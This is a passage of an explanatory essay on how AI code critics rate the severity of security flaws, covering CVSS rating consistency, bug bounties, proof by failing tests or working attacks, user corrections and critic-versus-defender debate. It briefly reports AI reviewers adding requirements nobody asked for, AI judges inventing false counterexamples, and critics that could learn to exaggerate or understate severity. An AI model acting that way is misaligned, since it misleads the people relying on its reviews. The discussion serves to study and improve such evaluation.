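When Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about severity, Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer, with exceptions such as when there is credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw. Maintainers have a reason to play down flaws in their own work, but Zhang and colleagues' data are somewhat reassuring, at least about software makers. Relative to NVD's scores, software makers' scores were about 1.2 points higher than those of other organisations, after allowing for factors such as description length, while researchers' scores were about 1.1 points lower.

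Bug bounties are the closest human parallel to an approval reward, because a more serious report may earn more money. Companies that run bounties disagreed with NVD unusually often about a flaw's impact, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may emphasise certain impacts to qualify for payment. This is weak evidence of exaggeration, because the data included only four such companies, and their overall scores weren't detectably higher than other organisations' when they differed from NVD's.

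Measured consequences, such as recorded attacks, lost data or hours of downtime, depend much less on opinion than human ratings do. But they can take years to appear, and a dangerous flaw may never do any harm because someone fixed it in time. A critic trained only on recorded harm would learn that such flaws don't matter. Measured consequences are therefore more useful as an occasional check on human ratings than as the main training signal.

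Independent second ratings are becoming scarcer while AI critics report more flaws that need rating. NIST (2026), which runs NVD, announced in April that it would no longer routinely score a flaw that the registering organisation had already scored. The number of new entries had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST still prioritises flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and users can request a separate score for others.

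Fewer second ratings can also make raters look more consistent than they are. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of organisations that typically disagreed with NVD on at least one part of the score fell from 48% before 2025 to 16% afterwards. They plausibly credit better descriptions of the flaws. But their measure counts it as agreement when NVD never scored a flaw, so some of the drop may only reflect missing scores.

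### How consistently experts rate severity

Experts may rate the severity of the same problem differently at different times. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to rate written descriptions of common security problems. Nine months later, 59 of them rated two of the same problems again, and 68% changed the severity level of at least one.

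Participants gave a different severity level the second time in 51 of the 118 repeated ratings (43%). They were least consistent about a missing setting that helps protect browser cookies, where 15 of 27 people changed their answer. The typical flaw is probably easier to rate than these, because Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose cases that experts found hard, and some participants didn't consider the missing setting a vulnerability. People with more years of CVSS experience did no better in the first survey.

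By comparison, the security firms agreed with 88% of Claude's ratings on Anthropic's November dashboard. It would be odd for the firms to agree with Claude far more than experts agree with themselves. The flaws on Anthropic's list may be more clear-cut, and reproducing a flaw probably leads to steadier ratings than reading a short description. Alternatively, the firms may have seen Claude's ratings and tended to keep them.

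Random disagreement does less harm to training than these figures suggest. Wunder and colleagues recorded 27 ratings that rose and 24 that fell. If a reference rating is 2 points too high as often as it is 2 points too low, the expected severity stays the same, and so does the critic's best report under the squared penalty. Training needs more ratings, or the average of several blind ones, to reach the same result.

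A consistent bias among raters is worse, because the critic learns it. If the raters always assume the worst about how people have set up the software, a perfectly trained critic will too, and a maintainer with a safer setup will think it exaggerates. Zhang and colleagues retrained an existing model that predicts the parts of a CVSS score from a flaw's description. When they tested it against scores from Wordfence, a company that protects WordPress sites, its accuracy at predicting whether an attack needs a user to do something was about 40% below the published figure. Wordfence and NVD often disagree on this point. A company should therefore decide whose standards it wants before it collects ratings, and tell the critic which ones apply.

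### Proof that a flaw exists and proof that it matters

People argue less about severity when the critic has to demonstrate what goes wrong. But a demonstration may prove less than it seems to.

| Check | Does it show that the flaw exists? | Does it show how much the flaw matters? |
|---|---|---|
| A test that fails | Yes, if the test asks for what the program should do | No |
| A working attack in a simplified setting | Yes | Partly, because real defences might stop it |
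| A working attack on a realistic copy of the system | Yes | Largely, though not what the exposed data is worth |
| A severity correction from a user or maintainer | Not by itself | Yes for that project, if the person judged it well |
| A reply from a second model | Only if someone checks what it says | Only if someone checks what it says |
| Recorded attacks or damage | Yes | Yes, but often too late |

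For most programs, a failing test takes the least work of these proofs. Requiring one would eliminate many hallucinated bugs, because the critic has to name an input and the computer can run the program on it. Someone still has to confirm that the test is fair, since AI reviewers sometimes add requirements that nobody asked for. But even a fair test, such as one showing that the arithmetic program returned 7 instead of 9, can't show how much the flaw matters.

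A working attack is stronger evidence of severity because it shows what an attacker gains, though how much stronger depends on the setting. In one of Anthropic's benchmarks, Mythos turned known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks in 181 of 250 trials. According to Help Net Security, the test setup left out defences including the browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. The attacks prove that the flaws are real and let an attacker run code inside the engine, but not that a malicious web page could take over an ordinary user's computer.

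Building an attack can also correct experts' ratings. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, two analysts rated a flaw in runC, a program that runs software in isolated containers, after writing a working attack on it. NVD and the Linux companies Red Hat and Canonical had all scored the flaw as if the attacker needed no special privileges, while SUSE, another Linux company, had assumed low privileges. The analysts found that their attack worked only if the attacker already had full administrator rights inside the container. Under the CVSS formula, correcting this lowers NVD's score from 8.6 to 7.7. Both scores count as high, so the practical difference is small, but the same kind of hidden precondition lowered the Temporal flaw's rating from critical to low.

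OpenAI's Codex Security tries to build this kind of proof automatically. Where possible, it tests suspected flaws in a sandbox, an isolated environment where an attack can't do harm. If the user provides an environment that matches their own project, the tool can test a flaw in the running system and produce a working attack. This is probably the best automatic check on severity, because the matching environment includes some of the defences and settings that source code doesn't show. But preparing a realistic copy and building an attack both take work. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic spent almost $2,000 and up to a day of computing to turn one known Linux flaw into full control of a machine. That much effort is reasonable for a claim that would trigger an emergency response from a security team, but not for every comment on a routine code change.

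A critic could therefore be required to provide a working attack before calling a flaw critical. Without one, it would call the flaw "possibly critical" and name the conditions that someone still needs to check. However, some critical flaws are hard to demonstrate, and a strict rule would delay reports of them.

User corrections provide information that no test can, such as which data a company cares about most. OpenAI says Codex Security can use a changed rating to refine its description of the whole project, so one correction can improve the ratings of many later findings. For example, if the user explains that only administrators can open a certain page, the tool can stop rating every bug on that page as severe.

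However, users' corrections will mostly lower ratings, because people investigate critical findings first and may never open the low ones. Someone tired of alerts may also lower a rating that was right. If these corrections were the only feedback, the tool could learn to understate severity. Asking users to re-rate a random selection of low findings as well would reduce this risk.

### Letting a second model answer the criticism

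A second model could also challenge an exaggerated criticism before a person reads it. Elasky and colleagues tested a version of this with their weaker judges, on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. The critic and the model that wrote the answer argued their cases and replied to each other. For comparison, the judges also heard the model defend its answer without a critic.

In three of the five pairs of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points on a version of F1 that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one of the other two pairs, the judge had checked the answer itself in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in 31% with one.

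The replies added almost nothing. In the three pairs where the critic helped, judges who saw only its opening statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate at least 94% of the time. This counts against using a second model to answer every criticism, but there was little for a reply to correct in this study. The critics hadn't been trained to win, and when they made mistakes, they mostly approved wrong answers rather than inventing flaws in right ones. Replies might help more against a critic that exaggerates.

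It might also be more useful when the dispute is about severity, which the study didn't test. A defender of MinIO's code could point out that the attack requires a token that already gives full control, and a judge can check that more easily than a general claim that the flaw is minor.

Asking the judge for proof isn't enough if nobody tests it. The original instructions told the judge not to reject an answer without naming a specific input on which the program fails. In cases where the judge turned against an answer only after the full debate, Elasky and colleagues found that it tended to make up counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes. Removing this instruction and three others like it raised the smaller judge's score by about 8 points without a critic and hardly changed it with one. Since these were programming problems, running each program on the judge's input could have exposed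 the false counterexamples.
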